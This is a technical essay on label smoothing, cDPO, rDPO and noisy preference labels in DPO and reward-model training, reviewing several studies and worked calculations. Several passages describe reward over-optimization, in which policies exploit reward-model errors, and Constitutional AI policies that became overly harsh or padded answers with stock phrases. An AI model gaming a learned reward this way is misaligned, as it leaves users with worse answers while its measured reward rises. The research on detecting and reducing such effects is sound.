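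Im and Li (2025) state in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* that Anthropic's helpful-harmless data contains roughly 25–30% noise. They cite the study by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, in which ten reward models contradicted about a quarter of the labels on average. As calculated earlier, a model that had learned every majority preference could contradict that many labels even if no annotator had made a mistake.

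*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) divides problems with preference data into differences among annotators, pairs whose answers are hard to tell apart, and errors or inconsistencies. Zhang and colleagues' analysis of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 attributes most disagreement to individual preference. Cho and colleagues point out that most methods for noisy preferences don't directly handle labels that should be reversed or pairs with no clear winner.

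Each cause calls for a different change. A trainer might model groups of annotators separately, give less weight to pairs with similar answers, or correct the errors. Smoothing at one rate makes the same adjustment in all three cases.

### Errors and uncertainty as separate noise models

Although they describe Anthropic's data simply as noisy, Im and Li analyze two kinds of noise. The first is random mislabeling, in which every label has the same probability ε of being reversed. The second is uncertainty, in which the annotator prefers A to B with probability

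σ((r(A) − r(B)) / ω).

Here r is the true reward and ω sets how uncertain annotators are. Setting ω to 1 gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. As ω approaches 0, annotators almost always choose the answer with the higher reward, and as ω grows, their choices become nearly random. The table shows how often the recorded label favors the answer with the lower reward.

| Reward difference | Random mislabeling, ε = 0.1 | Uncertainty, ω = 0.5 | Uncertainty, ω = 1 | Uncertainty, ω = 2 |
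|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 27% | 38% | 44% |
| 2.2 | 10% | 1% | 10% | 25% |
| 5 | 10% | 0.005% | 0.7% | 8% |

The two models call for different corrections. Under the uncertainty model, the plain loss with many labels recovers every reward difference divided by ω. This shrinks all the differences by the same factor, so a trainer who knew ω could undo it by dividing β by ω. At ω = 1, no correction is needed. Changing β can't undo the effect of random mislabeling in this way. If real disagreement mostly follows the uncertainty model, there are no flips to correct, and the only reason left for smoothing is to reduce overconfidence from having too few labels.

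### Why ranking can survive many wrong labels

Im and Li ask how often a trained model ranks a new pair wrongly. They represent each prompt by its embedding, the list of numbers the network produces in its last layer, and assume the embeddings form two clusters on a sphere. The prompts in one cluster call for one answer and those in the other call for the opposite answer. The parameter γ measures how tight the clusters are, N is the number of training examples and d is the number of dimensions. With high probability, the error rate is at most

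c · exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ))),

where c is a constant, provided that ε stays below one half by a margin of order ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N / N).

The flip rate doesn't appear in the error bound and matters only through the condition, which is easier to meet with more data or tighter clusters. While the condition holds, correct labels outnumber flips by enough to keep the boundary between the clusters near its proper place. Near ε = 0.5, the error rises roughly linearly toward one half. The amount of data needed to tolerate flips grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), ignoring logarithmic factors. The term 1/(1 − 2ε)² also appears in Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' bound for rDPO, but here it applies to ordinary, uncorrected losses.

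The guarantee covers only the early part of training, before the boundary has moved far from its initial direction. The theorem also requires cos φ to be below 0.2 and tan φ to be at most √(log N), where 2φ is the angle between the clusters. Both conditions can hold only if N is greater than about 26 billion. The theorem may explain why ranking tolerates flipped labels, but it doesn't guarantee that ranking will tolerate them in any real preference dataset.

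Im and Li cover DPO, IPO and SLiC. They don't discuss label smoothing, but the smoothed loss meets their conditions on the shape of the loss for any α below one half. At the start of DPO training, every margin is 0, so each loss gives every pair the same gradient weight. The first update therefore points in the same direction under plain DPO, smoothing and rDPO, and differs only in size. On this analysis, smoothing should have little effect on how well a model ranks new pairs early in training.

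For the uncertainty model, the same guarantee holds with a small adjustment of order 1/d if ε is replaced with an upper bound on the expected share of labels that uncertainty reverses. Uncertainty reverses labels most often near the boundary between the clusters, so the correctly labeled examples are concentrated farther from it.

They also expect the result to hold when the flip rate varies between examples, with ε replaced by the average rate. That seems doubtful when the rate depends on the content of the pair. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, when flips depended on features such as answer length, models learned the errors as a rule.

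### Experiments with both kinds of noise

Im and Li first tested a linear model on artificial clusters, averaging over 100 runs. Accuracy stayed high over a wider range of flip rates when the clusters were tighter or there were more examples. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on two Anthropic datasets of statements, one about the desire to remove safety precautions and the other about the willingness to make "acausal trades", a kind of bargain between parties that can't influence each other. They chose these over the helpful-harmless data to get a cleaner starting point.

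The researchers measured how well the model separated the two kinds of statement by the distance between their average embeddings, which was 5.1 for the dataset on safety precautions and 18.3 for the one on trades. As they raised the flip rate from 0 to 0.5, accuracy dropped later on the better-separated dataset with DPO, IPO and SLiC. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated the statements better and tolerated more flips, while a smaller model separated them less well and tolerated fewer.

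To simulate uncertainty, they trained a simple classifier to supply the true rewards and chose ω so that the average share of reversed labels matched each flip rate. The required ω was about 2 for a 10% flip rate and 29 for 45%. The overall trends resembled those under random mislabeling.

This is evidence that ranking accuracy depends more on how clearly a model distinguishes the cases than on why the labels are wrong. But accuracy doesn't show whether the model learned the right strength of preference, which is where the two noise models differ most. The task is also much simpler than comparing two long answers. Im and Li recommend checking how well a model separates a dataset before choosing a noise-aware method, and leave tests of such methods to future work.

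### DPO, cDPO and rDPO on Anthropic's dialogues

In a test more directly relevant to smoothing, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained models on Anthropic's helpful-harmless data without adding label flips. A judge compared each model's answers with the answers annotators had preferred. The table shows the percentage improvement in win rate over the model before preference training.

| Model trained | Judge | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
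|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt2-large | Llama-2-13b-chat | 22.20% | 18.34% | 24.32% |
| Llama-2-7b | GPT-4 | 45.78% | 39.16% | 51.20% |

Smoothing came last on both models. The researchers say that rDPO did significantly better than the other two, but they report no error bars. The Llama-2-7b sample also seems small, because all three figures equal a whole number divided by 166, rounded to two decimals, and no smaller denominator produces all three. If 166 is the number of prompts, or the number of comparisons the starting model won, then DPO and cDPO are only 11 wins apart, which could easily be chance. The order was the same on gpt2-large, which gives the result a little more weight.

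The choice of rate also favored rDPO, because the researchers reused rDPO's best rate for cDPO. They trained gpt2-large with rates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and picked 0.1, which gave the highest accuracy on part of the test set. A lower rate might have done better, but they didn't try one. If a quarter of the labels were random flips, one might have expected 0.2 or 0.3 to do best. The result is therefore evidence against that reading of the 63% agreement rate, but it is weak because accuracy is a poor guide to the true flip rate.

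As in the film-review experiment, the order of the methods matches how far each loss lets the model move. If 75.5% of the labels on every pair favor the majority's answer, as in the earlier calculation from 63% agreement, the best margins are 0.87 for cDPO, 1.13 for DPO and 1.51 for rDPO. With the same β for all three, rDPO lets the model move farthest from its starting point and cDPO keeps it closest. A judge that simply preferred models that had moved farther would produce the same order even if none of the labels were wrong. Tuning β separately for each loss would have tested this explanation.

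### Chatbot Arena conversations and the role of β

Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2024) ran a search of that kind, though only for a few settings, in *The Paradox of Preference*, a paper from a workshop on negative results in language processing. They started from Zephyr-7B and used 5,240 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, with preferences from people and, separately, from GPT-4 Turbo. They flipped some of the preference labels and scored the trained models on MT-Bench, which has 80 multi-turn questions and uses GPT-4 to grade the answers from 1 to 10. Each score below is an average over four runs. The starting model scored 6.75.

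| Labels flipped | DPO, human labels | cDPO, human labels | DPO, GPT-4 Turbo labels | cDPO, GPT-4 Turbo labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.72 | 6.72 | 6.99 | 6.99 |
| 5% | 6.76 | 6.56 | 6.96 | 6.73 |
| 25% | 6.73 | 6.28 | 7.01 | 6.31 |
| 50% | 6.70 | 6.34 | 7.08 | 6.37 |
| 75% | 6.58 | 5.38 | 6.98 | 5.46 |

cDPO scored lower than DPO at every level of added flips. The same was true in seven of eight comparisons on two larger datasets, UltraFeedback and Stanford Human Preferences, which comes from Reddit votes. The exception was the Reddit data with half the labels flipped, where cDPO led by 6.40 to 6.24. At that flip rate the labels say nothing about which answer is better, so the lead can't come from recovering people's preferences.

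The Chatbot Arena scores are hard to interpret as a test of noise. Plain DPO on human labels did slightly worse than the starting model even without added flips. Reversing three quarters of GPT-4 Turbo's labels lowered DPO's score by only 0.01. A model that had learned much from those labels should have become clearly worse. Either the model learned little about which answers were better, or MT-Bench didn't measure what it learned.

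The study also probably never tested smoothing on unaltered labels. At 0% flips, cDPO and DPO have identical scores to three decimal places on all four sets of preferences, so those scores are not a separate result for smoothing. They would match if α were set to the flip rate, since cDPO with α = 0 is the same as DPO. But at 50% flips, α would then be 0.5, every gradient weight would start at zero, and the model should have stayed near its starting score of 6.75. It scored 6.34 with human labels, so the study may have set α some other way.

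For human labels with 5% flipped, Devanathan and colleagues tried eleven values of β for each method, from 0.001 to 0.9. Tuning raised DPO's score from 6.76 to 7.08 and cDPO's from 6.56 to 7.06. They conclude that DPO still does better, but tuning shrank the gap from 0.20 to about 0.015, which is negligible on a 10-point scale. This is the clearest sign so far that smoothing can appear worse because both losses use the same β, even though they let the model move different distances. The dataset had no validation set, so they may have chosen β by its score on the benchmark, which would inflate both scores. They tuned cDPO at only this one flip rate because of the cost.

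### Smoothing in a generative reward model

Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) are much more favorable to smoothing in *GRAM*, where they call it "critical" to training their reward models. GRAM is a generative reward model that reads the prompt and both answers and predicts the letter A or B, instead of giving each answer a score. It first learns to write pairs of answers without seeing which one is preferred, then learns to predict the preference, with smoothing at α = 0.1. The smoothed loss is the same as for other reward models, with the difference between the model's raw scores for the letters A and B as the margin.

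The ablation compared GRAM's smoothing with what the paper calls vanilla smoothing, using the 3-billion-parameter version of GRAM. It measured accuracy on 1,000 held-out pairs from Unified-Feedback, the training source, and on RewardBench, which comes from other sources.

| Model | Smoothing | Unified-Feedback | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard generative model | None | 65.3% | 78.8% |
| Standard generative model | Vanilla | 66.2% | 79.0% |
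| Standard generative model | GRAM's version | 66.7% | 80.2% |
| GRAM | None | 68.4% | 82.1% |
| GRAM | Vanilla | 69.1% | 82.5% |
| GRAM | GRAM's version | 70.6% | 83.6% |

GRAM's smoothing raised accuracy in every comparison, by 1.4 to 2.2 points. That consistency is encouraging, but calling smoothing "critical" seems too strong. On RewardBench, smoothing added 1.5 points to GRAM, whereas the first training stage added 3.3 points without smoothing. Each Unified-Feedback score also has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, because the test set has only 1,000 pairs.

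Vanilla smoothing helped less, probably because it spreads the remaining probability over the model's whole vocabulary, whereas GRAM's formula divides it only between the two letters. If all of the roughly 128,000 tokens in the Llama 3 vocabulary share the 10%, the target for the wrong letter is less than one in a million. The best margin between A and B is then about 14, compared with 2.2 under GRAM's formula, so vanilla smoothing would hardly limit the model's confidence in a preference. In the 8-billion-parameter comparison, adding vanilla smoothing to the standard generative model gained 1.1 points on Unified-Feedback and 0.7 on RewardBench, but lost 0.8 on a third test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

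Wang, Gan and colleagues also tried several smoothing rates on the 8-billion-parameter GRAM. Accuracy peaked at 71.9% on Unified-Feedback with α around 0.01, and at 85.1% on RewardBench with α = 0.1. Rates above 0.1 lowered both. The tenfold difference between the best rates makes more sense if smoothing stops the model from relying too heavily on patterns that help only on pairs from its training source. If the best rate matched the share of wrong training labels, it would have no obvious reason to differ so much between the two tests.

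The experiment therefore measures generalization (performance on unfamiliar data), not robustness to noise. The researchers didn't flip any labels or estimate how many were wrong. They also don't say who labeled Unified-Feedback, so we can't attribute the gains to how smoothing handles human disagreement.

Their result differs from the one on Anthropic's dialogues partly because the two studies measure different things. GRAM's accuracy depends only on which answer the reward model ranks first, so smaller margins don't reduce it, whereas they can hurt a DPO model. Wang, Gan and colleagues also used the 8-billion-parameter reward models to train a language model with reinforcement learning. Its win rate on AlpacaEval was 6.75% with the standard generative reward model and 8.82% with the vanilla-smoothed one, a difference equivalent to about 17 of the benchmark's 805 prompts.

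## Overconfidence, later optimization and the choice of rate

Smoothing barely reduces the influence of a wrong label, so the better argument for it may be that it limits overconfidence. Some earlier results fit this view. In Wang, Zheng and colleagues' experiments, smoothing clearly helped on the pairs with the most trustworthy labels, and policies trained against their smoothed reward model moved away from the reference policy more steadily. Wang and colleagues found that smoothing raised the accuracy of their reward model GRAM on data with no added label errors. Whether lower confidence helps depends on what the trainer wants to improve.

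### Ranking, calibration and the policy trained afterward

Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs on which a reward model gives the preferred answer the higher reward. For calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and outcomes, *RewardUQ* (2026) uses the standard measure, the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by probability and averages the gap in each bin:

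ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × |observed frequency − average predicted probability|.

What most trainers want in the end is a good policy, meaning a language model that writes better answers after training on the reward.

A reward model's accuracy, its calibration and the policy optimized against it can change separately. Suppose a model assigns a reward margin of 1 to every pair and is right 73% of the time, which matches its predicted probability. Doubling every reward leaves its accuracy at 73% but raises its predicted probability to 88%, so its expected calibration error (ECE) goes from 0 to 15 points. With the same KL penalty weight β, the optimal policy also moves twice as far from the reference in log-odds. Doubling β as well restores the original policy but leaves the calibration error unchanged at 15 points.

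A trainer can therefore correct uniform overconfidence after training, without smoothing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing step function from reward scores to observed win rates. It also warns that the right mapping differs between domains such as coding and creative writing, and becomes outdated as the policy changes during reinforcement learning. Smoothing has a similar limitation because it sets the model's confidence on the training pairs, not on the answers a later policy will write.

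Calibration also depends on which labels count as the truth. In the running example, a prediction of 82% matches the recorded labels but is 8 points below the careful annotators' preference. Smoothing at α = 0.1 moves a well-fitted prediction to 75.6%, which is too low by either standard. Smoothing improves calibration only where the model would otherwise be overconfident.

In practice, accurate reward models also tend to be well calibrated. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) compared reward models' probabilities with how often the models picked the best of four answers in the RewardBench 2 benchmark. Calibration correlated strongly but imperfectly with accuracy. The link was strongest for safety and for detecting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions, where a small error can make an answer entirely wrong. *Learning Ordinal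 Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports that its 32-billion-parameter reward model had an accuracy of 81.0% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 10.6%, compared with 69.6% and 26.7% for the baseline. A further-tuned version reached 90.9% and 5.2%.

None of this shows that improving calibration alone leads to a better policy. Thies and colleagues leave the effect on later fine-tuning to future work. In *RewardUQ*, a comparison of reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, model size and initialization mattered most.

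### When optimization finds the errors

Over-optimization means training so hard against a learned reward that the reward keeps rising while real quality falls. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with three possible answers. The reference model produces each of the first two 49% of the time and the third 2% of the time. Their true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The learned reward is 0.6 times the acceptability plus 0.4 times a spurious score.

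Suppose the spurious scores are 0, 0 and 1. The rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst answer has the highest reward. If a tester drew pairs of different answers from the reference model, this reward would still rank 92% of them correctly, because the third answer is so rare. The best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales, with these results:

| β | Probability of the worst answer | Average reward | Average acceptability |
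|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 0.454 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.525 | 0.818 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.559 | 0.780 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.626 | 0.471 |

Halving every reward at β = 0.05, which is equivalent to doubling β, would raise average acceptability from 0.780 to 0.818 without correcting the ranking. A smoothed reward model could improve a policy in the same way. But a trainer who had already tuned β would gain nothing from shrinking every reward by the same factor.

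*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that accuracy on held-out pairs doesn't guarantee a good policy, because optimization pushes the policy toward answers that the reward model scores too highly. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues from theory that over-optimization comes mainly from errors among high-reward answers, and that ranking the best answers correctly is enough to guide training. Smoothing might help if those errors come from memorized labels, but it adds no information about rare answers missing from the dataset.

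Some over-optimization would remain even with perfect labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes it to the growing difference between the policy's answers and those the reward model was trained on. It shows that standard training may miss the best policy even with unlimited data, and proposes repeatedly correcting the reward model for the current policy's answers.

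*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) observed over-optimization in human ratings. Under ordinary PPO, the ratings had improved by step 79 but fallen severely by step 158, although the learned reward kept rising. The ratings continued to improve under the paper's method, BSPO, which discourages answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. BSPO also outperformed the baselines after the researchers added 15% label noise. So constraining the policy can reduce over-optimization without changing the labels.

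Heavy smoothing reduces a reward model's confidence, which could also slow reinforcement learning. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a policy can learn very slowly from even a perfectly accurate reward model if the policy's likely answers get nearly the same reward. Halving every reward reduces the variance of the rewards by three quarters. Implementations that rescale rewards would remove some of this effect.

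### Clamped probabilities in Constitutional AI

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), an early use of softened preferences, replaced human judgments of harmlessness with a language model's. The researchers showed the model two answers and a principle drawn at random from a set of 16, asked which answer was less harmful, and used its probabilities for the two options as soft labels. These worked much better than hard labels, and the researchers suspected this was because the probabilities were already fairly well calibrated.

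The researchers also had the labeling model reason in writing before choosing. The model usually named its preferred answer in this reasoning, so its final probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Without a limit on these probabilities, the trained policy learned to give more extreme responses. Clamping them to 20–80% improved results slightly, and clamping them to 40–60% improved results further, so they used the narrower range.

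Clamping changes only the probabilities outside the range, whereas smoothing moves every probability toward one half. The two have nearly the same effect on labels already close to 0 or 1, for which the 40–60% range corresponds to α = 0.4. The margin that minimizes the loss is then only 0.41. The researchers chose this range to prevent extreme behavior, not to match an estimate of how many labels were wrong. This supports the view that softer targets can help for reasons other than correcting errors.

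The evidence is qualitative and concerns AI-generated labels. Clamping may also have made the policy less extreme simply by reducing the influence of harmlessness relative to helpfulness. The reward model trained on 182,831 of these AI-labeled harmlessness comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. If the human labels remained hard, each had a gradient weight of 0.5 at the start of training, compared with 0.1 for a clamped label.

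Clamping did not fully prevent over-optimization. When the researchers trained these policies for too long, some became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to hostile prompts.

### Replacing labels with the model's predictions

Zhu and colleagues soften labels gradually during training. Their method, iterative data smoothing, starts with the recorded labels and repeats two steps in every epoch:

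1. Train the reward model on the current targets.
2. Replace each target y with (1 − u)y + uσ(h), where σ(h) is the model's new prediction and u is an update rate.

The language-model experiments used u = 0.7. If the model gives a recorded choice a margin of 1 after the first epoch, its target falls from 1 to 0.81. If the margin is −2, the target falls to 0.38, which favors the other answer. After three updates, the original label contributes less than 3% of the target. The method can therefore reinforce the model's own errors, as can other methods that use a model's predictions to assess its training labels.

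Zhu and colleagues analyze the method for a fixed set of options. If annotators have compared two options many times, the margin reaches the observed preference before the targets change much, so the model learns that preference. With few comparisons, the targets move toward one half before the margin has grown, and the model remains close to indifferent between the two options.

Their theorem states that the equations for this process have only one resting point, at a margin of 0. That is true when a pair's labels disagree, so the method still relies on stopping in time. But it isn't true of a unanimous pair, which includes any pair with a single label. If s is the speed at which the margin responds to its target, the equations for such a pair become

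dh/dt = s(y − σ(h)) and dy/dt = u(σ(h) − y).

Together they keep h/s + y/u constant. Starting from h = 0 and y = 1, the process ends where σ(−h) = (u/s)h. This is a finite margin, so each pair has an equivalent smoothing rate:

| Target speed relative to margin speed, u/s | Final margin | Equivalent α |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 1.63 | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | 3.36 | 0.03 |

The margin speed s rises with the number of comparisons, so the method smooths well-supported pairs less, as uniform smoothing can't.

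For their main experiment, Zhu and colleagues relabeled Anthropic's helpful-harmless data with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which also served as the true reward. They trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Under the plain loss, these began to overfit after one or two epochs, while the test loss under iterative smoothing kept falling. When they trained a 125-million-parameter policy with PPO, the true reward started to decline within a few thousand steps with the plain-loss reward model but continued to rise with the smoothed one.

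This is good evidence that softer targets can reduce both problems. The labels came from a Bradley–Terry model with no added flips, so label correction in Mitchell's sense can't explain the gain. But the researchers compared their method with the plain loss, not with smoothing at one rate, so we don't know how much adapting the targets to each pair helps. They also restored the best checkpoint after each epoch because poor targets could damage the model.

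*RRPO* (2025), on emotional speech synthesis, used ordinary label smoothing to limit the reward model's overconfidence. It combined smoothing with two other forms of regularization, so the effect of smoothing alone is hard to judge.

### Overlap with β and early stopping

In DPO, limiting the margin also limits how far the policy moves. Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) prove in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that when each pair has one label and shares no answers with other pairs, some optimal policies under plain DPO put nearly all their probability on answers that appear nowhere in the data. They instead train the policy to match the reward differences of a separate reward model. Like label smoothing, this gives each pair a finite target, but the target reflects what the reward model learned from all the labels. Their method worked about as well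 as DPO and IPO on unbiased datasets and significantly better on biased ones.

Raising β also keeps the policy closer to its reference. The table below shows how much a trainer using the plain loss would have to raise β to match smoothing at α = 0.1 and β = 0.1 for a preference pair with many labels.

| Share of labels for A | Best margin, plain loss | Best margin, smoothed | Matching β for the plain loss |
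|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.126 |
| 82% (running example) | 1.52 | 1.13 | 0.134 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 1.82 | 0.162 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.11 | 0.218 |
| 100% | No limit | 2.20 | None |

On contested pairs, smoothing is almost equivalent to raising β by 25 to 35%, but it restrains nearly unanimous pairs much more than the higher β would. This extra restraint is useful if those pairs are unanimous only because each has one label, but if people really do agree, it weakens preferences the model should learn.

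Early stopping can limit single-label pairs too. Suppose one pair's margin starts at 0 and grows at a speed equal to its gradient weight under the plain loss, σ(−h). After time t it satisfies h + e^h = 1 + t, which gives the following margins:

| Training time t | Margin | Smoothing rate with the same best margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 0.01 |

Stopping at t = 10 gives nearly the same margin as smoothing at α = 0.1, and IPO with a suitable β would move the policy about as far. The methods differ in a real network, which fits some pairs faster than others. Smoothing limits the margin on the fast pairs while the slow ones catch up, whereas early stopping ends training on both.

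Zhu and colleagues give a further argument for stopping early. They prove that when all rewards start equal, one training step ranks the options by their wins minus their losses. In their three-option example, the first option should win about 731 of 1,000 comparisons with the second. Even if it loses its only comparison with the third, its wins minus losses are about +461, compared with +1 for the third option. The single unlucky label therefore can't put the worst option on top after one step, although it can after unlimited training.

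### What a fair comparison must tune

Because these settings overlap, testing smoothing at only one β and one training length can't show whether smoothing adds anything. Devanathan and colleagues' search over β alone removed most of the gap between DPO and cDPO. A fair comparison would search over β, the learning rate and the stopping point for every loss, and also over α for the smoothed one, with the same number of trials for each method. For a separate reward model, the penalty used in reinforcement learning takes the place of β. The comparison should also match policies by their distance from the reference model and repeat the training with several random seeds.

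*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) comes closer to this standard than most papers. In its simulations, the researchers chose each baseline's main setting, including the flip rate for cDPO and rDPO, from a grid of three to seven values. They also note that if a shared penalty shrinks every method's rewards, a method that exaggerates rewards can appear more accurate than one trained on the correct labels. The same problem could favor rDPO over cDPO whenever β is too high for both.

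### Choosing the rate with noisy validation labels

The simplest way to choose α is to use the value in a library's documentation, such as Hugging Face's 0.1 for rDPO, but that value isn't chosen for the dataset and was meant for a different loss. Most people who want a better value try several rates and keep the one that does best on held-out pairs, but the labels on those pairs usually contain the same kinds of error as the training labels.

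Suppose a trainer has three models that have fully learned the running example, each with a different loss and with α = ε = 0.1. The average validation loss depends on who labeled the held-out pairs:

| Training loss | Prediction for A | Loss on recorded labels | Loss on careful labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 82% | 0.471 | 0.350 |
| Smoothed | 75.6% | 0.483 | 0.393 |
| rDPO | 90% | 0.501 | 0.325 |

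When scored against the recorded labels, the plain loss ranks first and rDPO last, although only rDPO recovers the careful annotators' preference. A model scores better on noisy validation labels if it predicts the noise. Noisy labels can also make smoothing look better than it is, since a softer prediction incurs a smaller loss when a held-out label is wrong.

Random flips don't distort a comparison by accuracy in this way, but accuracy can't help choose between the three models here because it is the same for all of them on this pair. If annotators consistently favor long answers, a model that learns that bias will also score higher on validation accuracy. A small set of carefully checked pairs would be a better test of the reward model. If the aim is a better policy, the trainer also needs to compare the policies' answers, because the best α for ranking may not be the best for later optimization.

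### Telling a flip rate from a smaller reward scale

A trainer could also estimate ε from the data. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) does this for comparisons in materials research, fitting a reward model on four fifths of the comparisons and estimating the flip rate on the remaining fifth. Estimating it on the training comparisons gives a value that is too low, presumably because the model has partly memorized the flipped labels.

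They then freeze the reward model and estimate the flip rate together with a scale, k = 1/ω, that multiplies every reward difference. The two are hard to separate. The flip rate corresponds to the random mislabeling that Im and Li analyze, and the scale to the uncertainty they analyze. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) distinguishes the same two models of an unreliable annotator, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) uses the scale to simulate annotators.

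The two models predict nearly the same votes on close pairs:

| True reward difference | 10% flips, k = 1 | No flips, k = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.8% | 59.9% |
| 1 | 68.5% | 69.0% |
| 2 | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| 4 | 88.6% | 96.1% |
| 6 | 89.8% | 99.2% |

With random flips, agreement can never exceed 1 − ε, but with a smaller scale it approaches 100% as the reward difference grows. The trainer would need nearly 2 million labels at a reward difference of 0.5 for the gap between these two predictions to reach two standard errors, but only about 70 at a difference of 4. A dataset without nearly unanimous pairs therefore contains little information about which model is right.

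The total number of surprising labels doesn't determine the flip rate. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a simulation in which 300,000 labels were drawn from a Bradley–Terry model with no separate flips, and 33.6% of them still differed from the noiseless labels. Using 33.6% as the flip rate would correct for flips that did not occur.

Even with many clear pairs, the data can't distinguish a flip rate of ε from a rate of 1 − ε with every reward reversed, so the trainer has to assume that ε is below one half. A more direct way to estimate ε is to include pairs whose right answer is beyond dispute and count the mistakes. With 200 such labels and a true error rate of 10%, the estimate would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points. But it would only measure mistakes on easy pairs, where they are probably rarest.
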